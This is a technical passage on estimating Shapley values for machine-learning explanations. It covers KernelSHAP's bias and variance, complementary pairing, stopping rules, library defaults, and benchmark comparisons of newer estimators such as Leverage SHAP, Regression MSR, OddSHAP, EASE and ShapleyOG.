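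KernelSHAP treats the coalitions as rows in a regression. Each coalition S becomes a list of zeros and ones that records which features are present, and the response is v(S). The regression looks for one coefficient per feature such that adding up the coefficients of the present features comes as close as possible to the observed values:

$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\beta_i=v(D)-v(\varnothing)$$

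$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The weight μ is the Shapley kernel. When the regression uses these weights and includes every coalition, its best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the loan example, the six coalitions with some but not all of the features each have a weight of 1/3, so an unweighted regression with the constraint returns 0.317, 0.267 and 0.017. The fit is not perfect, since it predicts 0.517 for payment history alone and the true value is 0.40.

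With more features, the kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, which come closest to isolating one feature's effect. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The regression then has 1,022 coalitions, and the 20 that contain either one feature or all but one carry 39% of the total weight.

When d is too large to evaluate every coalition, KernelSHAP draws n of them with probabilities proportional to μ and fits the regression to those. To see what this does to the error, write z for a coalition's list of zeros and ones. The solution depends on two averages over coalitions:

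$$A=\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}],\qquad b=\mathbb{E}\bigl[z\,(v(z)-v(\varnothing))\bigr]$$

$$\beta=A^{-1}\Bigl(b-\mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}b-v(D)+v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\Bigr)$$

KernelSHAP estimates both A and b from the sampled coalitions. Each estimate is unbiased, but the formula inverts the estimate of A, and a small bias can arise because the average of an inverse is generally not the inverse of the average. For example, a number that is equally likely to be 1 or 3 averages 2, but its reciprocal averages 0.67, not 0.5. Mayer and Wüthrich add the more technical objection that a sample can by chance contain too few different coalitions to determine the coefficients. The regression then has no unique solution, so KernelSHAP cannot be unbiased in the strict sense.

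### Removing the bias makes the noise worse

Much of current practice comes from Covert and Lee, who built an unbiased version of KernelSHAP and compared it with the original. Their version computes A exactly, which is possible because A depends only on the sampling probabilities and not on the model. The diagonal entries of A are always 1/2, and the others come from a short formula (with three features they are 1/6). Only b then needs sampling, and since the solution is linear in b, the result is unbiased.

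The unbiased version also had far higher variance than the original in the 250-run experiment on one census prediction. Covert and Lee repeated the comparison on 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 100 runs per prediction and 256 samples per run. On the census data, the average variance was 0.0208 for the unbiased version and 0.0007 for the original. On German Credit, it was 0.2561 for the unbiased version and 0.0002 for the original.

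The gap is easier to understand in an extreme case where the model outputs 0.20 for every coalition, so every attribution should be zero. The original regression returns zeros once it has enough different coalitions to find a solution. The unbiased version combines an exact A with a b that depends on the sampled coalitions, so its attributions scatter around zero. In the original, the chance errors in A and b come from the same coalitions and largely cancel.

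For the unbiased version on German Credit, Covert and Lee measured a squared bias of 0.0026, although the true value is provably zero. The measured value is about a hundredth of the variance, which is the noise expected to remain after averaging 100 runs. Such an experiment can therefore detect a bias only if it is large compared with the remaining noise. For the original version, the measured bias rounded to 0.0000 on all three datasets, so any real bias was too small to matter next to the noise. Covert and Lee recommend the original version for this reason, and the evidence supports them.

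### Pairing coalitions with their complements

Covert and Lee also introduced pairing to KernelSHAP. For every coalition in the sample, pairing adds the complement, which contains the features that the coalition leaves out. They then compared how many samples each of four estimators needed to reach the same error, averaged over 100 predictions per dataset. The table gives these sample counts relative to the best estimator's. The breast cancer model used 100 genes.

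| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German Credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
| Unbiased, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| Original | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| Original, paired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On average, the original KernelSHAP needed about nine times as many samples without pairing as with it. However, Covert and Lee's algorithm counts a coalition and its complement as one sample, although the pair needs two evaluations of the value function. If the table uses the same count, KernelSHAP needed only about 4.5 times as many evaluations without pairing on average, and about 1.2 times as many on the breast cancer data.

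Pairing works here for the same reason as in permutation sampling. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact when features interact at most two at a time, provided the sample contains enough different coalitions. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves more generally that, for any model, paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a larger regression with an extra term for every pair of features. The user therefore gets the benefit of modelling all two-way interactions without fitting them.

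Neither KernelSHAP nor permutation sampling is better in every respect, and newer estimators improve on both. In Mayer and Wüthrich's four-feature example, the paired versions of the two were about equally accurate for the same number of samples. With ten features, permutation sampling was clearly more accurate per sample, but each of its samples required about 20 coalition evaluations, against two for KernelSHAP. After adjusting for the number of evaluations, KernelSHAP was more accurate. With KernelSHAP, however, noise from a complicated part of a model can spread to simple features. In the five-feature example above, KernelSHAP with 100 paired samples gave the first feature −0.8593, while permutation sampling gave the exact value, −0.8153, from one pair of orderings.

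### Estimating the noise and deciding when to stop

KernelSHAP produces one regression from all its samples, so there are no individual credits whose spread would reveal the noise. Covert and Lee's solution is to divide the samples into batches of m, fit a separate regression to each batch, and see how much the results vary. If the variance falls in proportion to the number of samples, then after n samples

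$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\beta_n)\approx\frac{m}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\beta_m)$$

The batches reuse coalitions that the main regression already needs, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. Covert and Lee could confirm the 1/n rate for the original KernelSHAP only by experiment. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved it for large samples and derived a formula for the variance. In a test with four features and 1,000 repetitions, the formula was already accurate at 256 samples.

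The stopping rule compares the noise with the spread of the attributions. Let σᵢ be the estimated standard deviation of feature i's attribution after n samples. Sampling stops when

$$\max_i\sigma_i<t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\beta_i-\min_i\hat\beta_i\bigr)$$

where t is a tolerance such as 0.01. Since σᵢ shrinks as 1/√n, the user can also forecast the total number of samples needed:

$$\hat N=\frac{n}{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i\sigma_i}{\max_i\hat\beta_i-\min_i\hat\beta_i}\right)^2$$

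For example, suppose a lender has evaluated 4,000 coalitions for one applicant, in 20 batches of 200. The noisiest feature's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.030 across the batches, so the estimate from all 4,000 coalitions has a standard deviation of about 0.030 × √(200/4,000), or 0.0067. The largest attribution is 0.35 and the smallest is −0.05, a range of 0.40. With t = 0.01, the standard deviation has to fall below 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.004. The lender should need about 4,000 × (0.0067/0.004)², or 11,250 coalitions in total, which is about 7,250 more.

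Covert and Lee compared such forecasts with the number of samples that runs needed. The forecasts tended to be too high early on and became more accurate as samples accumulated. A forecast from very few batches is unreliable because it relies on an estimate of the standard deviation. With ten batches, that estimate is typically off by about a quarter, which puts the forecast off by about half.

### What the stopping rule misses

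The rule controls the noise relative to the full range of attributions, but users mostly care about which features rank highest. Suppose the lender continues to 11,250 coalitions and stops with a standard deviation of 0.004. The true attributions are 0.120 for income and 0.118 for debt. If both estimates have that standard deviation and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.0057, nearly three times the true gap. Debt would then rank above income in about 36% of runs, even though every run satisfied the rule. Determining the order of two close features requires testing the gap between them, and often a much larger budget.

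The rule also works less well when one feature dominates. If one attribution is 10 and all the others are between 0 and 0.2, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a standard deviation of 0.1. Estimates with that much noise are accurate enough for the dominant feature but almost useless for the others. A user who needs the smaller attributions should set an absolute limit on the noise instead.

The rule also does not account for bias, such as the shift K-means centres can cause, because bias moves every batch in the same direction.

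### Coalitions and background rows

So far, the calculations have assumed that each coalition value is exact. In practice v(S) is an average over background rows, and when those rows are a random sample from a larger dataset, they add noise of their own. If an explanation uses M sampled coalitions and the same R sampled rows for each of them, the variance of an attribution is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\approx\frac{s_c^2}{M}+\frac{s_b^2}{R}$$

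Here s_c² is the variance that one coalition contributes. Shapley values are linear, so an attribution against a set of background rows is the average of the attributions against each row separately. The other term follows from this, and s_b is the standard deviation of those one-row attributions. The calculation requires M × R model runs.

For the lender's noisiest feature, the standard deviation is 0.030 with 200 coalitions, so s_c is about 0.42. We assume that attributions computed against single past applicants vary with a standard deviation of 0.20.

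| Coalitions | Background rows | Model runs | Noise from coalitions | Noise from rows | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 200,000 | 0.0095 | 0.0200 | 0.0221 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 400,000 | 0.0067 | 0.0200 | 0.0211 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 400,000 | 0.0095 | 0.0141 | 0.0170 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 0.0195 |

Doubling the coalitions doubles the number of model runs but reduces the error by only 5%, because most of the noise comes from the rows. Doubling the rows instead reduces the error by 23%. For a fixed number of model runs, the best split between coalitions and rows makes the two sources of noise equal. They are nearly equal in the last row of the table.

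If every batch uses the same 100 rows, the spread between batches reflects only the noise from sampling coalitions. In the first case, the estimated standard deviation would be 0.0095, when the real one is 0.0221. To include the noise from the choice of rows as well, the user has to draw new rows for each batch, unless the goal is to compare against those 100 rows specifically.

With the budget split this way, halving the combined error takes four times as many coalitions and four times as many rows, or 16 times as many model runs. Covert and Lee avoid this by drawing a new random row for each sampled coalition instead of averaging over many rows. Each coalition value is then noisier, but both kinds of noise shrink as more coalitions are sampled, so halving the error takes only four times as many model runs. They developed the method to explain a model's behaviour across a whole dataset,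 where the averaging approach was too slow to finish. The same argument applies to a single prediction when the background data is large.

### Current software defaults

The SHAP library offers both estimators. According to SHAP's *Permutation explainer*, permutation sampling is now the default for tabular data with too many features for exact computation, partly because it needs no regularisation settings. It runs each ordering forwards and backwards. For d features, one such pair takes 2(d + 1) coalition evaluations, each over all the background rows, and the older `shap_values` function runs ten pairs by default, according to SHAP's documentation. Tessl, a company that publishes software documentation, lists a limit of 500 evaluations when the explainer is called directly. That limit allows about 12 pairs with 20 features, but only two with 100.

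KernelSHAP uses 2d + 2,048 coalitions by default for d features, according to SHAP's documentation. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation lists the same default for its own version and encourages users to experiment with the number. This budget covers every coalition for up to 11 features. With 12 features there are 4,094 coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones, so KernelSHAP has to sample. The budget then grows slowly, reaching 2,448 coalitions at 200 features, only 376 more than at 12.

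The library allocates this budget sensibly. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes how it starts with the coalitions of one feature and of all but one, then adds the other sizes in pairs, moving towards the middle. With d features, the regression divides all two-way interactions correctly after the first 2d coalitions, provided the model has no higher-order interactions.

A less visible default, feature selection, can cause more trouble. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, KernelSHAP in the SHAP library has defaulted to `num_features(10)`, which selects ten top features before the final regression and assigns zero to the rest. The attributions still add up to the correct total, so the credit that belonged to the excluded features goes to the selected ones. A lender with 20 application fields would see at least ten zeros and could easily conclude that those fields had no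 influence. A larger sample budget does not remove this bias. Anyone who needs values for all the features should switch the selection off and record that they did.

SHAP also limits the background data by default. Its `Independent` tool, which fills in absent features from tabular data, keeps at most 100 of the rows it receives. A user who supplies 40,000 past applicants gets a comparison with 100 of them. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, the library logs a message when it drops rows, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). The same release corrected how `shap_values` calculates the evaluation limit for permutation sampling, so the same code may use a different budget after an upgrade.

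These defaults fix the amount of computation and let the error vary. The R package kernelshap instead uses Covert and Lee's stopping rule, which keeps sampling until the estimated error is small enough. Its two main functions are *kernelshap*, for the regression, and *permshap*, for permutation sampling. Both compute exact values for up to eight features and report standard errors when there are more.

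| Software | When sampling stops by default | Standard errors by default |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, KernelSHAP | After 2d + 2,048 coalitions | No |
| SHAP, permutation sampling | After 500 evaluations, or ten pairs with `shap_values` | No |
| R, kernelshap | When t falls below 0.005, or after 100 rounds | Yes |
| R, permshap | When t falls below 0.01, or after 10d rounds | Yes |

The R functions also report whether each explanation met the tolerance. Users should check this, because a run that reaches its limit on rounds still returns values. According to the *permshap* documentation, the Python library provides neither standard errors nor early stopping, although SHAP's permutation explainer lists an `error_bounds` option that is off by default. Python users can estimate the standard errors by running the explainer ten times with different random orderings and calculating the standard deviation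 for each feature. The average of the ten runs is a better estimate than a single run, and its standard error is that standard deviation divided by √10.

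## Comparing Shapley estimators at the same budget

Most software offers permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, but researchers have published many other estimators of Shapley values, several of them in 2026. With the same number of model evaluations, the best of these cut the squared error more than a hundredfold on some models but barely reduce it on others. Which estimator is most accurate depends on the budget, the model and the measure of error.

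### What to hold fixed

All estimators in a comparison should estimate Shapley values for the same model, input and value function. Otherwise, an accurate estimator of marginal Shapley values would look inaccurate when scored against conditional ones. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for models of data that vary over space and time, computes separate exact attributions for each way of filling in absent features and scores each method only against those that use the same way as the method.

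The budget should count every evaluation of the value function, including those for both coalitions in a complementary pair and those in any trial run. Papers often state the budget as a multiple of the number of features, d, so a budget of 40d is 800 evaluations for a model with 20 features.

A single run can be accurate by chance, so a comparison needs many seeds. It also needs several inputs and models, because an estimator's noise depends on how the features interact. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) used 30 seeds on each of 15 explanation problems with 13 to 111 features.

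Finally, the comparison needs a reference value. When there are too many coalitions to enumerate, researchers often explain a tree ensemble, because its exact Shapley values are quick to compute. However, a comparison that uses only tree models can give a misleading ranking. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* tested eleven methods, including one that evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. That method had the lowest error on a tree model for breast cancer data but came ninth on a language model, where such interactions matter.

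### Three measures of error

Let φ be the target and φ̂ the estimate. The mean squared error averages the squared error over features:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2$$

The relative squared error divides the total squared error by the squared size of the target, so that explanations with large and small attributions are comparable:

$$\text{RSE}=\frac{\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}$$

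Precision at k is the share of the estimate's top k features that belong to the target's top k.

These measures can rank two estimators differently. Suppose estimators P and Q explain the same prediction:

| | Income | Debt | Savings | Loan size | MSE | RSE | Precision at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | | | |
| P | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.0042 | 0.103 | 1.0 |
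| Q | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Q is far more accurate by either squared error, but it swaps debt and savings and so gets one of the top two features wrong. P's errors are larger but don't change which features are in the top two.

For a single prediction, MSE and RSE always rank estimators the same way, because they differ only by a constant factor. Their rankings can differ when a study averages over several predictions. Suppose a second applicant's attributions are all a tenth as large. P's errors shrink in proportion, while Q again puts debt 0.02 too low and savings 0.02 too high. Q still has the lower average MSE, 0.0002 against 0.0021. But Q's error is large compared with the second applicant's attributions, so its average RSE is higher, 0.25 against P's 0.10.

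Most of the comparisons below use squared error. If one estimator has a quarter of another's squared error at the same budget, the other usually needs about four times as many evaluations to match it. Squared error does not measure how often an estimator finds the right top features.

### When the reference is noisy

Some problems are too large to enumerate and have no exact algorithm, so the reference has to come from a very long run. If that run is unbiased and independent of the estimates under test, its error adds to theirs:

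$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\phi-\phi_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\phi_{\text{ref}}-\phi\rVert^2$$

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, faced this problem in two of their six benchmarks. They treated the 50 American states as players and measured how much each state's data improved an income model. Their reference used 4,000 evaluations per state, while the estimators they tested used up to 200. If the reference method's squared error is inversely proportional to the budget, the reference has a twentieth of the squared error that the same method would have at 200 evaluations per state.

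That is enough to compare mediocre estimators but may not be enough for excellent ones. Suppose the reference has a squared error of 0.001, and two estimators have true squared errors of 0.001 and 0.0001. Their measured errors would be 0.0020 and 0.0011, so a tenfold advantage would look less than twofold. On a chart, both curves would flatten near 0.001 as the budget grew.

Estimating the reference's own error, for example from the spread between batches, shows which differences are too small to interpret. *MotionBench-XAI* measures the remaining error of its references directly for problems with more than 12 players. The reference also needs its own random draws. If it continues the run under test, the two share some errors, and the estimator looks more accurate than it is.

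### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weight in its regression, which is a sensible heuristic but not the best choice for a regression. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced it with a rule from statistics. The leverage score of a row in a regression measures how much the fit depends on that particular row. If X is the matrix of all rows and x is one of them, the score is

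$$\ell=x\,(X^{\top}X)^{+}x^{\top}$$

where the plus sign denotes a generalised inverse. Calculating this for 2^d coalitions would normally be hopeless. Musco and Witter proved that here, after accounting for the constraint on the total, a coalition's score depends only on its size and is proportional to 1 divided by the number of coalitions of that size. To sample by leverage, one can therefore pick a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability and then pick a random coalition of that size.

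The change moves samples towards medium-sized coalitions. With 100 features, about 20% of KernelSHAP's draws are coalitions that contain either one feature or all but one, compared with about 2% for Leverage SHAP. The regression then reweights the sampled coalitions, so both methods still converge to the Shapley values.

Leverage SHAP has a guarantee for finite budgets. Let Z be the full regression matrix, y the weighted coalition values and φ the true Shapley values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate satisfies

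$$\lVert Z\hat\phi-y\rVert^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\lVert Z\phi-y\rVert^2$$

after a number of evaluations of the order of d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ). For a fixed ε and δ, the budget therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

The inequality bounds how well the estimate fits the coalition values, rather than the error in the attributions. The one does imply the other. The true Shapley values are the best possible fit with the correct total, so any excess in the fitting error must come from errors in the attributions. For this particular matrix the conversion is exact, and it gives

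$$\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2\le\varepsilon\,d\,\lVert Z\phi-y\rVert^2$$

In the loan example with three features, the right-hand side is 0.033ε. With ε = 0.1, the total squared error is at most 0.0033, compared with 0.172 for the sum of the squared attributions. The right-hand side would be zero if the features did not interact, so the bound depends on how far the model is from additive, which the user does not know in advance. The bound also leaves out the constant factor in the number of evaluations, so it cannot replace a noise estimate computed from the run.

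In Musco and Witter's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about 50% less error on average than the SHAP library's optimised version of KernelSHAP. The advantage was largest when the budget was small relative to the number of features, or when the coalition values were noisy, as they are when the user estimates them by averaging over a sample of background rows.

When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, KernelSHAP had no guarantee of this kind, and its accuracy was supported only by experiments and by results for very large samples. According to Musco and Witter, a unified analysis by Tyler Chen and colleagues, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, proves guarantees at finite budgets for both KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP still tends to be more accurate in practice.

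Two smaller modifications of KernelSHAP reduce the noise from its random draws. If the regression weights coalitions by how often they were drawn, a coalition drawn three times counts three times as much as one drawn once, even when their kernel weights are equal. Deterministic-weight variants instead calculate the weights from the known sampling probabilities. Layer-filling variants, such as the SHAP library's own version, evaluate every coalition of a given size when the budget allows, so those sizes add no sampling noise. Musco and Witter report that this helps substantially as the budget approaches the total number of coalitions.

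### Regression MSR

Regression estimators work well when a simple function fits the coalition values closely. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, developed a method that can use almost any such function and then corrects for its mistakes. It has three steps:

1. Evaluate a random sample of coalitions and fit a simple model h to their values.
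2. Calculate the exact Shapley values of h, which is fast if h is linear or a tree ensemble.
3. Use the sampled differences between v and h to estimate the Shapley values of the part that h missed, and add them.

This works because the Shapley values of v are the Shapley values of h plus those of v − h. If q(S) is the probability of drawing coalition S and m is the number of draws, the estimate for feature i is

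$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(h)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{S\ \text{drawn}}\frac{a_i(S)}{q(S)}\bigl[v(S)-h(S)\bigr]$$

where a_i(S) is the total weight of v(S) in the Shapley formula for feature i, positive if S contains i and negative if it does not. The name MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, because every coalition value contributes to every feature's estimate.

The loan example shows how much the simple model helps. Let h be 0.20, plus 0.30 if payment history is present, plus 0.30 if savings is present. Its Shapley value for payment history is 0.30, and the target is 0.317. The model matches v exactly for four of the eight coalitions and is too high by 0.10 or 0.20 for the rest. If each draw picks one of the eight coalitions with equal probability, the variance per draw is:

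| Method for payment history | Variance per draw | Draws for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No model (h = 0) | 0.995 | 9,953 |
| Linear h, then correction | 0.0286 | 287 |

Without a model, the estimator has to recover small differences from large positive and negative terms. With the model, only the residuals are noisy.

The calculation assumes that h was known before the draws. In practice h has to be learned, and using the same coalitions for learning and correction causes bias. A flexible model can fit the coalitions it was trained on almost perfectly. Their residuals are then close to zero, and so is the correction, even if the model is wrong about all the other coalitions. Cross-fitting avoids this bias. Witter and colleagues divide the sample into ten parts, train on nine, use the tenth for the correction, and repeat until each part has been held out once. The average of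 the ten results is unbiased.

Cross-fitting makes little difference for linear models. Witter and colleagues proved that if the linear model is fitted with Leverage SHAP's weights and corrected on the same sample, the correction is exactly zero, so the result is the same as Leverage SHAP's. Their cross-fitted version, Linear MSR, had 17% more error than Leverage SHAP on average. Cross-fitting matters more for tree ensembles. It was more accurate in 90 of 112 combinations of dataset and attribution rule, including rules other than the Shapley value, and the version without it typically had 1.8 times the error. Cross-fitting took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long because it trains ten models instead of one.

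### Where the elevenfold improvement comes from

The paper's main comparison uses eight datasets and 40 evaluations per feature. Witter and colleagues explained neural networks on the four smaller datasets, where they could enumerate the coalitions, and random forests on the four larger ones. Compared with Tree MSR, the version that uses tree ensembles, the average relative squared error was 11 times as high for Permutation SHAP, 6.5 times as high for KernelSHAP and 3.4 times as high for Leverage SHAP. The table gives each estimator's error as a multiple of Tree MSR's.

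| Dataset | Features | Permutation SHAP | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 12 | 245 | 90 | 31 |
| Forest Fires | 13 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Real Estate | 15 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Bike Sharing | 16 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Independent (synthetic) | 60 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 79 | 802 | 393 | 279 |
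| Communities (crime) | 101 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Ratio of average errors | | 11 | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The improvement over Permutation SHAP ranges from almost nothing to a factor of 800, so the figure of 11 does not describe any particular dataset. Two datasets, Adult and Bike Sharing, account for about 86% of Permutation SHAP's average error. The largest factors are also not the most useful. On the health survey, Permutation SHAP's error was already only about 0.5% of the size of the attributions, and few users would want to reduce it further. On Bike Sharing, Tree MSR reduced a typical error of about 8% to 2.5%, a difference that could easily change a ranking.

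Tree ensembles may do well on the larger datasets partly because they imitate random forests, but Tree MSR also had a clear advantage on three of the four neural networks. The budget matters more, because the trees cannot learn much from too few coalitions. Witter and colleagues found that Tree MSR did worse than KernelSHAP at very small budgets, but that its lead over Leverage SHAP widened as the budget grew.

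### Proxy SPEX and the value of correction

Proxy SPEX, which Butler and colleagues introduced in 2025, also fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions. It then converts the trees into a sum of interaction terms (a Fourier representation), keeps the most influential terms and calculates the attributions from those. It does not correct for the difference between the trees and the real model, so part of its error may remain even with a larger budget.

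This is a good trade-off at very small budgets, where a correction would mostly add noise. Witter and colleagues report that Proxy SPEX beats KernelSHAP with up to about five evaluations per feature but does worse with moderate or large budgets. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also point out that the work needed to extract the interaction terms grows exponentially with tree depth, so Proxy SPEX has to discard many terms. Their own method, ProxySHAP, computes the attributions directly from the trees in polynomial time. It can add the same kind of correction as Regression MSR. They found this correction reliable for single features but sometimes harmful for interactions among several features.

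*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* includes the same boosted trees with and without the correction, which allows a direct comparison. At roughly 100 evaluations per feature, the corrected version had lower error on all eight value functions, by factors of 1.4 to 12.

The same paper introduced OddSHAP, which models only the part of the value function that can affect the Shapley values. If the same amount is added to v(S) and to the value of the complement of S, for any S, no Shapley value changes. In the loan example, payment history alone and the other two features together both give 0.40, and raising both to 0.50 would leave all three attributions as they were. Only the difference between each coalition and its complement matters:

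$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(\bar S)\bigr]$$

This explains why evaluating coalitions in complementary pairs works so well, since each pair gives this difference exactly. OddSHAP fits boosted trees to find the most important interactions that affect the difference, then runs a regression that includes them. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it skips the regression and returns the trees' attributions.

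Two of the eight value functions come from shapiq, an open-source library with many Shapley estimators and benchmark problems, called games. One is a sentiment model applied to a 14-token film review, and the other is an image classifier whose input is divided into 16 patches. Both are small enough to compute exact Shapley values as references. The table shows mean squared errors, in units of 10⁻⁵, next to the average rank among eleven methods across all eight value functions.

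| Estimator | Film review, 1,440 evaluations | Image, 1,705 evaluations | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Boosted trees, uncorrected | 36 | 4.6 | 5.00 |
| Regression MSR (trees) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.50 |

Regression MSR did slightly better on these two games. OddSHAP's better average rank comes from the other six value functions, all tree models with tabular or synthetic data.

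### EASE and a common formula for the error

Liu and colleagues showed that most of these estimators behave like Regression MSR, even when their formulas look quite different. Each relies on some function h that approximates the coalition values, either openly or as a by-product of its calculations. Apart from a remainder that shrinks faster than the main term, the variance for feature i is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\approx\frac1m\operatorname{Var}_q\left[\frac{a_i(S)}{q(S)}\bigl(v(S)-h(S)\bigr)\right]$$

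Two things therefore determine the noise: how closely h matches v, and how often the estimator samples the coalitions where the mismatch matters.

| Estimator | Approximation h | Sampling of coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | None | Fixed in advance |
| KernelSHAP | Linear | Fixed, mostly small and large coalitions |
| Leverage SHAP | Linear | Fixed, every size equally often |
| Tree MSR | Boosted trees | Fixed in advance |
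| EASE | Usually linear, fitted to minimise the variance | Learned from a pilot sample |

The unbiased version of KernelSHAP was much noisier than the original in Covert and Lee's experiments because it has no approximation to subtract, so its noise depends on the full size of the outputs (first row).

For KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, the formula is accurate only if the sample is large enough. Liu and colleagues proved that, for bounded outputs, a budget on the order of d log⁴d is enough for KernelSHAP and d log²d is enough for Leverage SHAP. These are upper bounds on the budget required, so they do not show that KernelSHAP needs more samples than Leverage SHAP.

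EASE, which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, chooses both h and the sampling probabilities to make this variance small. It uses 20% of the budget for a pilot sample to find which coalition sizes have large weighted residuals. It then draws most of the remaining coalitions from those sizes, and fits and corrects h with cross-fitting.

In the loan example, the linear model left a variance of 0.0286 per draw with equal sampling. If the user knew the residuals and sampled each coalition in proportion to its weighted residual, the variance would fall to 0.0133. EASE cannot reach this variance because it has to estimate the residuals and gives all coalitions of the same size the same probability.

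Liu and colleagues tested EASE on six benchmarks with up to 200 evaluations per player. Two were the income problems with 50 states, and the other four explained an image classifier with 16 patches and random forests with 30, 79 and 101 features. The version of EASE with a simple, nearly linear h had the lowest error over most of the budget range on all six. It led clearly on the income and image problems but only slightly on the random forests, where Regression MSR came closest.

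Controlled experiments support the explanation that EASE gains most where h fits badly. Liu and colleagues built value functions with 40 players and varied how much of the structure came from single players and pairs. EASE's advantage over Regression MSR shrank as that share rose from 25% to 75%. Better sampling helps little when a linear model already explains nearly everything. The rankings also changed with 80 or 160 players. A version of EASE that let each player's effect vary with coalition size fell behind the simpler one because it had too few evaluations per player to learn from.

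### Choosing each coalition as the run proceeds

EASE adjusts its sampling once, after the pilot, while *ShaplEIG* (June 2026) does so after every evaluation. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of each untested coalition and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then evaluates the coalition that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. This works very well on a small budget, but refitting the model after every step is slow. A run with 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours, not counting the evaluations themselves.

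ShapleyOG, from November 2026, is a faster version of ShaplEIG. Rundel and colleagues combined the Gaussian process with OddSHAP's idea, so the model has to represent only differences between complementary coalitions. They also refit the Gaussian process only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. These and other changes made ShapleyOG 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, with almost the same accuracy on average.

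The researchers compared ShapleyOG with six estimators, including Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR and OddSHAP, at budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget and matched the accuracy of OddSHAP, the runner-up, with as few as half the evaluations. On a forest-fire dataset with 13 features, however, its average rank was worse than third at every budget. The comparison did not include EASE, so it does not show whether ShapleyOG or EASE is better.

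Counting only evaluations favours methods like ShapleyOG, because it ignores the time the estimator spends choosing them. On the larger problems, ShapleyOG needed about a minute of computation beyond the evaluations themselves for 2,048 evaluations, and about 15 minutes for 8,192. If each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, 2,048 of them take only about 20 seconds, and the user would do better to run OddSHAP with more coalitions. When each evaluation took about 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG had the lower error for the same total time. A value function that averages over 100 background rows can easily take that long.

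Another estimator, *Adalina* (2026), is designed to keep memory use proportional to the number of players and to estimate a wide family of attribution rules. For Shapley values, the paper reports that unbiased KernelSHAP can be significantly more accurate, so Adalina is a poor choice for ordinary feature attributions.

### Which estimator for which budget

When an exact calculation is infeasible, the comparisons suggest the following choices. The limits are approximate because they depend on how complicated the interactions are.

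| Evaluations per feature | With 20 features | With 100 features | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Up to 100 | Up to 500 | Proxy SPEX, if a larger budget is impossible |
| 5 to 40 | 100 to 800 | 500 to 4,000 | Leverage SHAP, or KernelSHAP with pairing |
| Over 40 | Over 800 | Over 4,000 | Tree MSR or OddSHAP; EASE where a linear fit is poor |
| Any, if each evaluation takes 0.1 seconds or more | Up to about 8,000 | Up to about 8,000 | ShapleyOG |

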